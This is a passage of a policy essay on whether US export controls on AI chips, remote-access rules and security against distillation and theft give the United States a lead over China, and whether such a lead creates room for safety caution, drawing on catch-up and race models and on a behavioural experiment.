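Nobody knows exactly how much compute China rents. In April, ChinaTalk estimated in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that the country had about 2.8 million H100 equivalents in total, but warned that no tight estimate was possible, partly because of renting. It thought then that rented chips made up more than a third of the total. By November, it had a new model and a lower estimate of about a fifth. Singh reports that the Institute for Progress expected renting to supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

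Rented chips matter more than their share suggests because they are in large clusters that can train frontier models, while Chinese-made chips often are not. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented clusters supply a third of the compute that China could use for the most advanced models. That is roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents, about what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

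The Biden administration took limited steps to close this gap in its AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration suspended the rule before it took effect (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024 and a revised version, by 369 votes to 22, in January 2026, but the Senate had passed neither.

The Bureau of Industry and Security acted without the new law, releasing a rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies with Chinese parents access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). ChinaTalk converts that limit to about 760 H100s; frontier developers use hundreds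 of thousands.

The rule also applies to chips already in place. A data centre needs a licence to start renting them to Chinese firms above the limit, and providers that were already doing so have 90 days to get one. Using an intermediary does not avoid the requirement. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that training a model on a Chinese firm's behalf does not avoid it either. Suppliers must ask who the data centre's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Separately, they need licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion.

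The rule still has several gaps. ChinaTalk notes that it does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. Operators also need no licence for chips used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank what people see in an app. DayOne runs the two largest sites in Johor, the Malaysian state where most of this renting happens, and gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. If officials interpret the exemption broadly, much of that business could continue.

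The Bureau's legal authority is also uncertain. The Bureau used to advise companies that export law did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the Bureau had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Anyone challenging the rule in court could cite both facts.

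ChinaTalk estimates that for every ten percentage points of rented compute the rule stops, China would reach a given level of frontier compute a little over a month later by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would require stopping about half of it. Delays are this long because China's compute grows slowly. The Institute for Progress expects it to rise from 4.6 million H100 equivalents to 8.8 million in 2027, and at that rate a country that lost a third of its chips would need seven or eight months to replace them.

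But delaying China's compute by six months doesn't keep American models ahead for six more months. ChinaTalk makes the same point, noting that China can also advance by copying.

### Copying the results

A follower can benefit from the leader's chips without having any of them. The most open way is to read published research, although American researchers publish fewer of their methods than they once did.

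Distillation takes more effort, because a developer has to open accounts with an American company and ask its model a very large number of questions. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this despite its ban on Chinese customers, and China rejects the accusations. Anthropic is an interested party because it sells the models, but it also quotes a former ByteDance researcher who described distillation as a shortcut that saves Chinese laboratories from building their own data pipelines.

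Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports an Institute for Progress estimate that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would be worth about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation lets China make up roughly half of that. The actual lag is about six and a half months. Distillation would then explain most of the puzzle that the lag formula left open. However, published methods, poached staff and stolen secrets would also shorten the lag, and comparing chips with test scores can't separate their effects from those of distillation. The estimate is therefore better evidence that China learns a lot from American developers than that it does so through distillation in particular.

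American companies can limit distillation by checking customers' identities, watching for suspicious patterns of questions and sharing what they find. Anthropic wants Congress to declare the practice illegal. None of this is likely to stop it completely, since a company that sells access to a model has to let customers see its answers. Keeping the model private would stop it, but the company would lose the revenue from selling access.

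The worst case for a compute lead is theft of a model's parameters, which closes the gap for that model at once, whatever the ratio of chips. Chip controls keep some value even then, because a thief with few chips could run the model for only a few users and would struggle to train a successor. But the controls also make theft more attractive. ChinaTalk asks whether Chinese efforts to steal parameters and algorithmic secrets will intensify now that renting compute is harder, and concludes that American laboratories need better security.

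### Chip controls against security

Gan compares these levers in the catch-up model, where the follower starts six months behind and would need twelve months to catch up if the leader halted.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Months added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | – |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 1.3 |
| Own research runs 25 per cent slower | 13.5 months | 1.5 |
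| Diffusion runs at half the rate | 14.9 months | 2.9 |

The second and third rows represent restrictions on chips, and the last represents better security around algorithms. Halving diffusion adds more than twice as much time as halving the growth of research capacity, so security seems more effective. Gan does not model what any of these changes would cost or whether a government could achieve them.

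The comparison is less even than it looks. Halving the growth of research capacity leaves the follower's starting speed untouched, and a year later the follower still has 71 per cent of the capacity it would otherwise have had. Halving diffusion takes full effect on the first day. Gan's Proposition 5 gives a fairer comparison, for small cuts of equal size:

- Cutting the follower's own research by a small fraction adds that fraction of the lag to the catch-up time.
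- Cutting diffusion by the same fraction adds that fraction of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag.

If the lag is six months and the catch-up time is twelve, a 10 per cent cut in either diffusion or research adds about 0.6 months to the lead. If the catch-up time is nine months, which fits China's chip count better, the cut in diffusion adds 0.3 months, while the cut in research still adds 0.6. The case for putting security first depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, which nobody has measured.

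Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a cut in compute slows research by a smaller percentage. Slowing the follower's research by 10 per cent would mean taking away 19 per cent of its research compute, and slowing it by 25 per cent would mean taking away 44 per cent. If the November rule stopped all renting and took away a third of Chinese developers' research compute, their research would slow by about 18 per cent. In Gan's model, this adds only about a month to the time they need to catch up.

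The model also shows why chip controls without security may do little to protect a lead while the leader keeps moving. A follower that falls further behind has more to copy, so the gap settles where the follower's own research plus what it copies, a + δG, matches the leader's speed. Suppose diffusion supplies 80 per cent of the follower's progress and the lag is six months. If chip controls ended the follower's own research entirely, the lag would grow to only 7.5 months. Halving the diffusion rate, δ, would double it to twelve.

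The result changes once the leader pauses. A follower with no research of its own would never quite catch up, because it could close only a fraction of the remaining gap each month. Chip controls may therefore barely change the observed lag but still let the leader pause for longer without losing too much of its lead. They allow a longer pause only if the follower can't steal the model at which the leader paused.

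### Electricity and a steady policy

A chip adds to a country's usable compute only if there is power to run it, and China has the advantage in electricity. Chhabra told the Senate that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. China also keeps 80 to 100 per cent more capacity than it needs, while regional grids in America typically keep a reserve of about 15 per cent. With so little spare capacity, new American data centres may have to wait for power stations and transmission lines to be built.

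This has not yet ended the United States' lead. ChinaTalk cites a forecast that American data centres will have 56 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026. The Envision campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites, has a planned capacity of two gigawatts. Plentiful electricity helps China make up for inefficient chips by letting it run more of them, but it does not make up for a shortage of chips. China's advantage in electricity would matter far more if its factories began making chips in large numbers while American data centres were still waiting for grid connections.

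The lead also depends on investment. Heffernan reports a Goldman Sachs projection that five large American companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, compared with $102 billion by China's major technology companies. A fall in American investment would slow the growth of the lead even if the export controls worked perfectly.

Keeping export controls steady has proved harder than supplying data centres with power. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 in China. It reversed the decision in July, after Jensen Huang lobbied in the Oval Office, according to The New York Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*. Officials hoped the sales would keep China reliant on American chips and delay Chinese ones, Sims reports in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition,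 then backed off*. Five months later the administration approved the H200, while members of Congress were trying to restrict the renting of chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the two moves together as "mixed signals" about American aims.

The November rule came out of a similar disagreement. The Bureau's announcement attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the Bureau is part of the Commerce Department, which has to enforce the rule. Critics had accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of delaying action on diverted chips. Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November after reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. IndustryWeek's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, three days after Trump publicly urged it to. This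 made ChinaTalk doubt that Commerce would enforce the rule vigorously. The Bureau also has discretion over licences, since it will review applications case by case and has published no criteria.

Frequent policy changes are themselves harmful, because a Chinese company that expects Washington to cut off its chips has reason to invest in Huawei even while it can still buy from Nvidia. The United States can then end up both supplying China with chips and encouraging it to do without them. AI Central, another newsletter, argues that Chinese planners learned from each reversal not to depend on American suppliers.

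### Does the lead compound?

Anthropic believes that a well-defended lead would grow, because extra chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. It claims that the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they close the routes for smuggled and rented chips and stop distillation.

Anthropic gives no calculation for the range, but we can check it with the lag formula. If the leader's effective compute grows fivefold a year, a 12-month lead requires a compute ratio of 5 to 1, and a 24-month lead requires 25 to 1. If it grows 15-fold, the ratios are 15 to 1 and 225 to 1. The study Anthropic cites projects a ratio of 11 to 1 under tighter controls, which gives a lead of 11 to 18 months. The lower half of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible if the United States stops the leaks. Reaching the upper end would require either a much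 larger ratio or strong compounding.

So far there is little sign that a compute lead compounds. The five largest American owners of chips raised their share of the world's compute during 2024 and 2025, yet estimates of China's lag in 2026 were still about four to eight months. Leaks may have hidden the effect, as Anthropic would say. Extra experiments may also bring diminishing returns, in which case a larger advantage in chips would add less than Anthropic expects. Given Anthropic's commercial interest, its forecast needs more independent support than it has.

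### Do controls make China self-sufficient?

Critics of the controls expect instead that a lead based on denying China chips will undermine itself. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that the controls have pushed Huawei to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China and have cost American and allied chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars. It also argues that DeepSeek built advanced models despite them. On this view, Chinese engineers learn to do more with less because chips are scarce.

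Export controls plausibly help Chinese chipmakers improve, mainly by bringing them customers. Beijing had subsidised chipmaking for years before 2022, but Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy inferior chips while they could get Nvidia's. The controls gave Huawei buyers, whose money and technical feedback it needs to improve. Chinese suppliers' rise to 41 per cent of the market is consistent with this argument.

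Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main industrial programmes long before the controls, and that those programmes have not produced competitive chips in quantity. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's push for self-sufficiency. But Beijing evidently shared that worry, since it kept hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong to protect domestic chipmakers.

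That decision weakens the case for selling chips as well. If Beijing restricts imports even when Washington allows them, its drive for self-sufficiency no longer depends on American policy. The controls probably sped up that drive, but lifting them now would neither undo that nor end the drive. Controls on chipmaking machines are also less open to the objection, because a ban on lithography machines makes it harder for Chinese factories to supply the extra customers that a chip ban gives them.

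More efficient training also does less to close the gap if both sides can use it. If a Chinese laboratory finds a way to train a model with a third of the usual compute and publishes it, American developers can apply the same method to ten times as many chips. The method would help China more if the laboratory kept it secret, or if the United States had halted and China only needed to reach a fixed level.

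### How soon powerful AI arrives

Both sides could be right, over different periods. A factory that China starts building today may take years to produce chips in volume, so the controls can hold back China's compute in the short run while strengthening its chip industry in the long run. Which effect matters more depends on when very powerful AI arrives.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues that the value of chip export controls depends on whether superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at all mental tasks, is near. It draws on an article in which Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman asked whether AI progress would accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long period. If superintelligence is near and hard to imitate, delaying China by a few years could decide who has it first, which would justify large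 sacrifices to keep the controls. If it is far off, the delay will end before superintelligence arrives, and the controls will have shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and left it to Chinese competitors.

AI has kept improving quickly since February 2026, when Brookings judged that progress had hit a wall and concluded that Trump was right to loosen the controls. By April Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and combine software flaws on its own, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had fixed in all of 2025. The best score on Epoch AI's index also kept rising at the faster rate that began in 2024. This does not prove that superintelligence is close, but it removes the main reason Brookings gave for thinking it is not.

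The commercial cost also looks modest for now. Licensed sales to China made up about 2 per cent of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026, and total revenue still doubled in a year. Without controls, sales would presumably have been larger, and the cost would grow if Huawei used its protected home market to compete abroad.

The conditional argument still holds when its premise fails, and it applies equally to a government that wants the lead for safety. If the most dangerous systems are two or three years away, China's chip factories probably can't grow fast enough to erase the lead before then, and leaks are the more urgent problem. If those systems are fifteen years away, today's chip controls may have little effect by the time anyone needs the extra months.

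## The argument that a lead gives room for caution

For a compute lead to reduce the risks from AI, all of the following have to be true:

1. A compute lead gives the leader better models than the follower has.
2. The resulting lead contains slack, so the leader can give part of it up without being overtaken.
3. Slack lowers the pressure on the leader to cut corners.
4. The leader uses the slack for caution.
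5. Caution by the leader makes the outcome safer.

The American case gives some support to the first premise, since the United States has roughly ten times China's compute and its models are about seven months ahead. This section covers how much slack a lead contains, what a leader gives up by using it, and whether a lead relieves the pressure to hurry. The next two sections cover whether leaders use that slack for caution and whether their caution helps.

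### Who makes the argument

Amodei gave his example of spending six months of a two-year lead on safety because he worried about close races. He told Schneider that if the United States and China were nearly even, both would rationally keep pushing, because the technology has so much economic and military value. Opponents of American safety laws say that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down, and he called that argument "absolutely correct". Even with export controls, he expected that the United States would need to speed up somewhat, which would leave it less time to be careful.

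Amodei returned to the idea in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 19,000-word essay. Semafor summarised the essay's position as that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Amodei argued that withholding chips and chipmaking equipment would slow the autocracies, giving democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead. He expected this buffer to last no more than a few years, because China would eventually make its own chips.

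Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more dramatic version of the case in 2024, in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". With a two-month lead, he expected the United States to race through the development of superintelligence with no margin for safety. With a two-year lead, it could "cash in" part of its advantage by delaying for six months at a critical moment, or by moving a large share of its compute to research on controlling AI. The AI Futures Project estimated a lead of four to eight months in 2026, which is much closer to Aschenbrenner's two-month scenario than to his two-year one.

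Anthropic made a similar argument in May 2026. It expects that if Chinese laboratories are level with or close behind American ones, companies in both countries will feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to adopt safety rules for fear of falling behind. But safety is only one of its reasons for wanting a lead of 12 to 24 months. It puts more weight on stopping authoritarian governments from setting the terms on which the world uses AI, and it also wants democracies to adopt AI faster.

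### How much slack there is

In Amodei's example, the leader gives up six months, a quarter of a two-year lead, and keeps 18 months. Giving up six months of a seven-month lead would leave only one month, and giving up a quarter of it would provide less than eight weeks.

The leader has somewhat more room if it stops completely, because the follower then has less and less to copy. If the follower needed eight or nine months to catch up, a six-month halt would still leave the leader two or three months ahead. However, a halted laboratory needs time to restart, and a government can't be sure how large its lead is. A government that assumed a lead of four months, the low end of Epoch AI's range, would be unlikely to risk a six-month halt, even if its true lead were eight months.

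How much time the leader can use for caution also depends on how far ahead it wants to finish. A government content to finish a week ahead could use nearly all of a seven-month lead this way, while one that wanted to finish six months ahead could use only one month. This complicates Aschenbrenner's argument, because he also thought that a lead of "mere months" could be militarily decisive during very rapid AI progress. A government that believed him would be reluctant to give up any of those months.

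### What caution costs

The lag formula can put a rough price on caution. If the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, reducing its compute from C₁ to C₂ sets it back by

ln(C₁/C₂) / ln 15 years.

A safety rule that used up 2 per cent of compute would set the leader back 0.0075 years, or just under three days. Moving half of the compute for building stronger models to safety work would set it back 0.26 years, or about three months, and a halt would set it back by as long as the halt lasted.

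| Form of caution | Cost to the leader | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent levy on compute | 3 days | 1 per cent |
| Half of capability compute moved to safety | 3 months | 44 per cent |
| Three-month halt | 3 months | 43 per cent |

In this calculation, the leader reaches every later level of capability three days late with the levy, or three months late with the halving. The delay stays the same from year to year because the leader's compute keeps growing at the same rate.

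The faster the frontier advances, the more of a lead a halt uses up. Halving the compute spent on capabilities uses 30 per cent of a tenfold compute lead at any rate of growth. A three-month halt also uses 30 per cent if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, but half if it grows 100-fold. Some kinds of testing take a fixed number of weeks however fast the models improve, so they would use up more of the lead when AI was advancing fastest.

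These estimates leave out the algorithms that a laboratory fails to discover when it has fewer chips for experiments. On Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute, halving research compute slows research to 71 per cent. If that held for all of its work on algorithms, the leader would lose six weeks every year on top of the initial three months. Under the 2 per cent levy, the extra loss would be a day and a half a year. The follower would share some of this loss, since it would have fewer American methods to copy.

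A halt may set the leader back less than the table shows, because new chips keep arriving during it. After the halt, the leader could train its next model on more chips. If the halt had stopped only its progress on algorithms, the lasting setback would be about 12 days for each month of the halt, plus the time it took to train the new model.

### How expensive are safety rules?

The 2 per cent figure is based on an estimate by Scott Alexander in the Astral Codex Ten essay. He was considering rules like those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results to the government.

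Alexander guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, had budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work itself, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more it would cost to train a future model. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would matter more than this direct cost, and suggested 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for outside audits and devices to track the location of chips. The total of 2 per cent would reduce a tenfold compute advantage over China to 9.8-fold.

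He conceded that he might be wrong by a factor of ten, and that there might be ten such rules. Ten rules that each raised costs by 10 per cent would multiply the cost of a training run by 2.6. Under the lag formula, that would mean a loss of about four months, more than half of the present lead, so his conclusion depends on the rules staying few and cheap.

He replied that other policies matter far more. He cited an Institute for Progress projection that selling advanced chips to China could cut the American compute advantage to about 2:1. A fall from 10:1 to 2:1 would shorten the lead by about seven months, compared with three days for the safety rules. He also argued that some safety rules could lengthen the lead. For example, SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and better security would also keep out Chinese spies.

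Rohit Krishnan's reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* in Strange Loop Canon, agreed with most of Alexander's points. But Krishnan thought direct costs were the wrong thing to measure, because compliance work slows down everyone else in an organisation. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, but he believed it held the business back by far more than that. He added that compliance might put off the talented young researchers laboratories want to hire. He also worried that sensible first rules would create a bureaucracy that keeps growing, as he thought had happened in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the attacks of September 2001.

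This objection is stronger than the Facebook example suggests. A levy delays the leader once, but friction that slows research delays it again every year. Research that ran 2 per cent slower would lose about a week a year, and at 10 per cent slower it would lose more than a month. Neither writer has measured how much friction safety rules cause. Krishnan's comparison shows how many lawyers Facebook employs, but his view that they are a heavy drag on the business is his own judgement.

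The two writers disagree less about what a large lead would allow. Krishnan sketched a decision tree in which, if the race to self-improving AI is close, every month counts and rules that slow American companies would be a disaster. If the American advantage was durable, he thought there would be time for safety work and that going six months slower "might be fine". He also thought chip embargoes were probably a good idea.

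Alexander's estimate supports safety rules more than it supports a large compute lead. If adequate caution delayed a country by three days, a lead of a few weeks would be enough, and the country wouldn't need ten times its rival's chips. A large lead is useful for precautions that slow development much more, such as months of testing, a big shift of compute to safety research, or a halt.

### How slow the leader can go

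The leader could also keep developing stronger models at a reduced speed for years. Gan's Proposition 2 shows how slow it can go before the follower overtakes it. As before, the follower's speed is a + δG, its own research plus what it copies across the gap G. If the leader advances at a steady speed ν, the gap changes at the rate

ν − a − δG.

The gap G stops changing when G = (ν − a)/δ. If ν is at least as large as a, the gap never falls to zero, because a follower close to the leader has almost nothing left to copy. If ν is smaller than a, the follower eventually overtakes the leader, unless the leader first builds AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

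This would let the leader slow down a great deal, because the follower in Gan's full model does so little research of its own. A leader at full speed uses half its compute for capability research, but it could stay ahead with 0.86 per cent. If it cut capability research to 0.5 per cent and used a quarter of its compute for safety research, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

The minimum rises if the follower has more research compute, because the leader has to put at least as much compute into capability research as the follower does. If the follower had a tenth of the leader's research compute, which is closer to the chip counts, the leader would have to keep 5 per cent of its total compute on capability research. If China pooled its chips and had half as much research compute as the leading American project, the minimum would be 25 per cent.

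But slowing down shortens the catch-up time even if the leader stays ahead. With a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time, a leader that permanently halved its research compute would see the catch-up time gradually fall to a little over nine months. If it ran at half speed, the catch-up time would fall below seven months. A government that slows its companies early therefore has less time for a halt later, when the models may be more dangerous.

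### Why a clear lead could make a team more careful

Even a leader with months of slack might feel no less pressure to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of when a team with an advantage would choose to be careful. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

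Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that every team knows all the others' capabilities, and that the best team is ahead of the second by Δ.

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ.
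2. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster.
3. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the second team.
4. The second team therefore has no reason to cut its precautions further as long as s is no more than Δ/e.

The leader can adopt a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of enmity, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Doubling the lead to 0.4 reduces that chance to 20 per cent. The leader can be more careful because its rival would have to be very reckless to win.

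More enmity weakens this effect. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent instead of 20 per cent. The paper leaves out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come close to this attitude, accepting a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought they would otherwise lose to a rival.

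The leader also has to know how large its lead is before the lead can give it room for caution. When teams know only their own capabilities, they choose their safety levels without reference to the gap. When they don't know even their own capabilities, they all choose the same level.

On average, however, more knowledge makes this race more dangerous, because teams also learn when a rival is close behind. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. With five fully informed teams, the risk rises to 67 per cent.

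A later paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance and share the risk of a disaster. In that model, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Both this model and the earlier one favour letting a rival see a government's lead when that lead is large. They differ on close races, where the earlier model favours secrecy and this one favours openness.

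### Applying the model to months

Armstrong and colleagues measure the lead in units of safety, so a lead of 1 means the follower could not win even by dropping every precaution. Applying their result to the United States and China requires knowing how much time precautions take. If dropping all of them would save the follower a year, a seven-month lead would count as 0.58. That would allow complete safety at an enmity of 0.5, but would leave a 42 per cent chance of disaster at an enmity of 1. If dropping them would save only six months, the seven-month lead would allow complete safety at either level of enmity.

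Nobody has measured how much time a developer could save by skipping safety precautions. If Alexander is right that safety rules delay a developer by a few days, a follower would gain almost nothing by ignoring them, and even a small lead would remove the pressure on the leader to skip them. That pressure is strongest when effective precautions take a long time.

A leader's confidence in its own safety practices can add to the pressure. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "saviour's trap". In its model, a player that believes its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's gains an extra D(π_self − π_rival) from getting there first, where D is the damage from a disaster and π_self and π_rival are the chances that each side's AI is safe. If the damage is 10 and the player puts the chances at 90 per cent for its own AI and 70 per cent for its rival's,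 the extra gain is 2.

American developers have some grounds for such confidence. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, reports that only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. A leader sure of finishing first could collect the extra gain without hurrying, but one that is unsure has another reason to rush and can tell itself that rushing is the responsible choice.

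### An experiment on being ahead

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed how 338 participants, playing in pairs, behaved in such a race. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

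Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often than those who were behind, which is consistent with the argument from slack. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. But this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers left the player's first-round choice out of the analysis. The effect also reversed for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves.

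The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the tests they had planned did not find the effects they expected. Players took as many risks when the maximum was 90 per cent as when it was 60, and players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The experiment also did not assign leads at random. Players got ahead by choosing Unsafe more often than their opponents, so the leaders may have differed from the followers in other ways.

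The opponent's last move predicted a player's choice much more reliably. When one player chose Unsafe, the odds that the other would choose Unsafe in the next round rose by about 80 per cent. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a lead makes people careful and somewhat better evidence that recklessness spreads. Neither finding applies easily to governments, which have far more at stake than the players did.

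### Which rival is second?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the pressure on the leading team comes from the team in second place. If each company is a team, the second-placed team in 2026 is probably American, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closer to one another than China is to any of them. A seven-month lead over China does not reduce the pressure on a company whose nearest competitor is a few weeks behind. The national lead gives American companies room for caution only if something makes them act as one team.

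Amodei recognised this when he talked to Schneider. Competition between Western companies worried him less than competition with China, because a single law could bind all the Western companies and each would know that the others had to follow it. No authority can impose such a law on both the United States and China. On his account, export controls provide the buffer, but American companies can count on using it only if their government makes them all slow down together.

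## Whether a leading country uses its room for caution

A lead improves safety only if the leading country also uses the extra time to be cautious. The United States had some extra time in 2026, but no single person or office could decide how to use it. A handful of companies set the pace of AI development, and each had closer rivals than China.

### Rivals at home

StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Releases are even closer together. Anthropic released major models on 22 September and 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet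 With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source.

One company cannot use the national lead for caution on its own. Suppose company A is six weeks ahead of company B, and both are well ahead of China. If A stops for twelve weeks, B catches up after six and is six weeks ahead by the time A resumes. The company that didn't stop now has the most advanced model, and the country's lead over China is six weeks shorter than it would have been. The two companies could use a much larger part of a seven-month lead, but only by stopping together.

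A company may also believe that stopping alone would make the world less safe. One reader's comment on StanislavKrym's post illustrates this with invented numbers. If Anthropic thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60 per cent chance when a rival does, it will expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. This is the same "saviour's trap", but here the rival can be another company in San Francisco.

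Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for handling the most serious risks from its models, included a promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, weakened that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A seven-month American lead over China does not give Anthropic such a lead when another American company is a few weeks behind.

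In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes a general case for flexible rules. He says that when a company commits to a fixed list of safety requirements, the ones that matter little are likely to take up 95 per cent of its compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Voluntary frameworks are easier to correct than laws but also easier to weaken, so they are a poor guarantee that anyone will use a lead for caution.

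### The race as an argument against rules

A government could avoid this problem by making every company slow down at once. Abiri argues that governments have instead adopted what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that each month gained does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. A government that holds this view would not slow down for safety, however long its lead.

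According to Abiri, the view rests on three assumptions:

- Faster development produces a lasting lead.
- Safeguards slow innovation down a great deal.
- The extra speed does more for national security than the safeguards would have done.

He rejects all three. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Against the second, he says that clear rules reduce uncertainty and often help companies innovate. Against the third, he argues that deregulation makes cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrollable systems more likely, and that these would harm the leader too.

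His reply to the first assumption also weakens the case for caution, because if leads vanish within months, the leader has little time for safety work. The percentages also exaggerate how fast the lead is shrinking, since a small difference in scores can correspond to a lag of many months. His second reply draws on research that, as he notes, mostly concerns environmental regulation. One review he cites found that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. That is encouraging for reporting and testing requirements, but it provides little evidence about the effects of a six-month halt.

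Abiri is more convincing on how people have used the race argument. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and Google also stressed global competition. Any rules would apply to both companies, so they had an interest in making these claims. The United States then had every frontier model and several times China's compute, so its lead evidently did not stop people from citing the race as a reason to avoid rules.

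Part of the explanation is that the goal has no upper limit. Sullivan wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in 2022, and a government with that aim never has months to spare. The race argument is influential in American politics, but it does not always determine policy. The ban on state regulation never became law, and California, New York and Illinois later passed transparency laws for AI developers.

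In September 2026, President Trump rejected the slowdown in AI progress that Amodei had called for and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had supported, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. At the end of the month, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he signed an accord with six technology companies that covers internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei welcomed it for advocating steps similar to his own, but the accord is voluntary, and inspecting companies does not slow them down.

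### What stopped OpenAI

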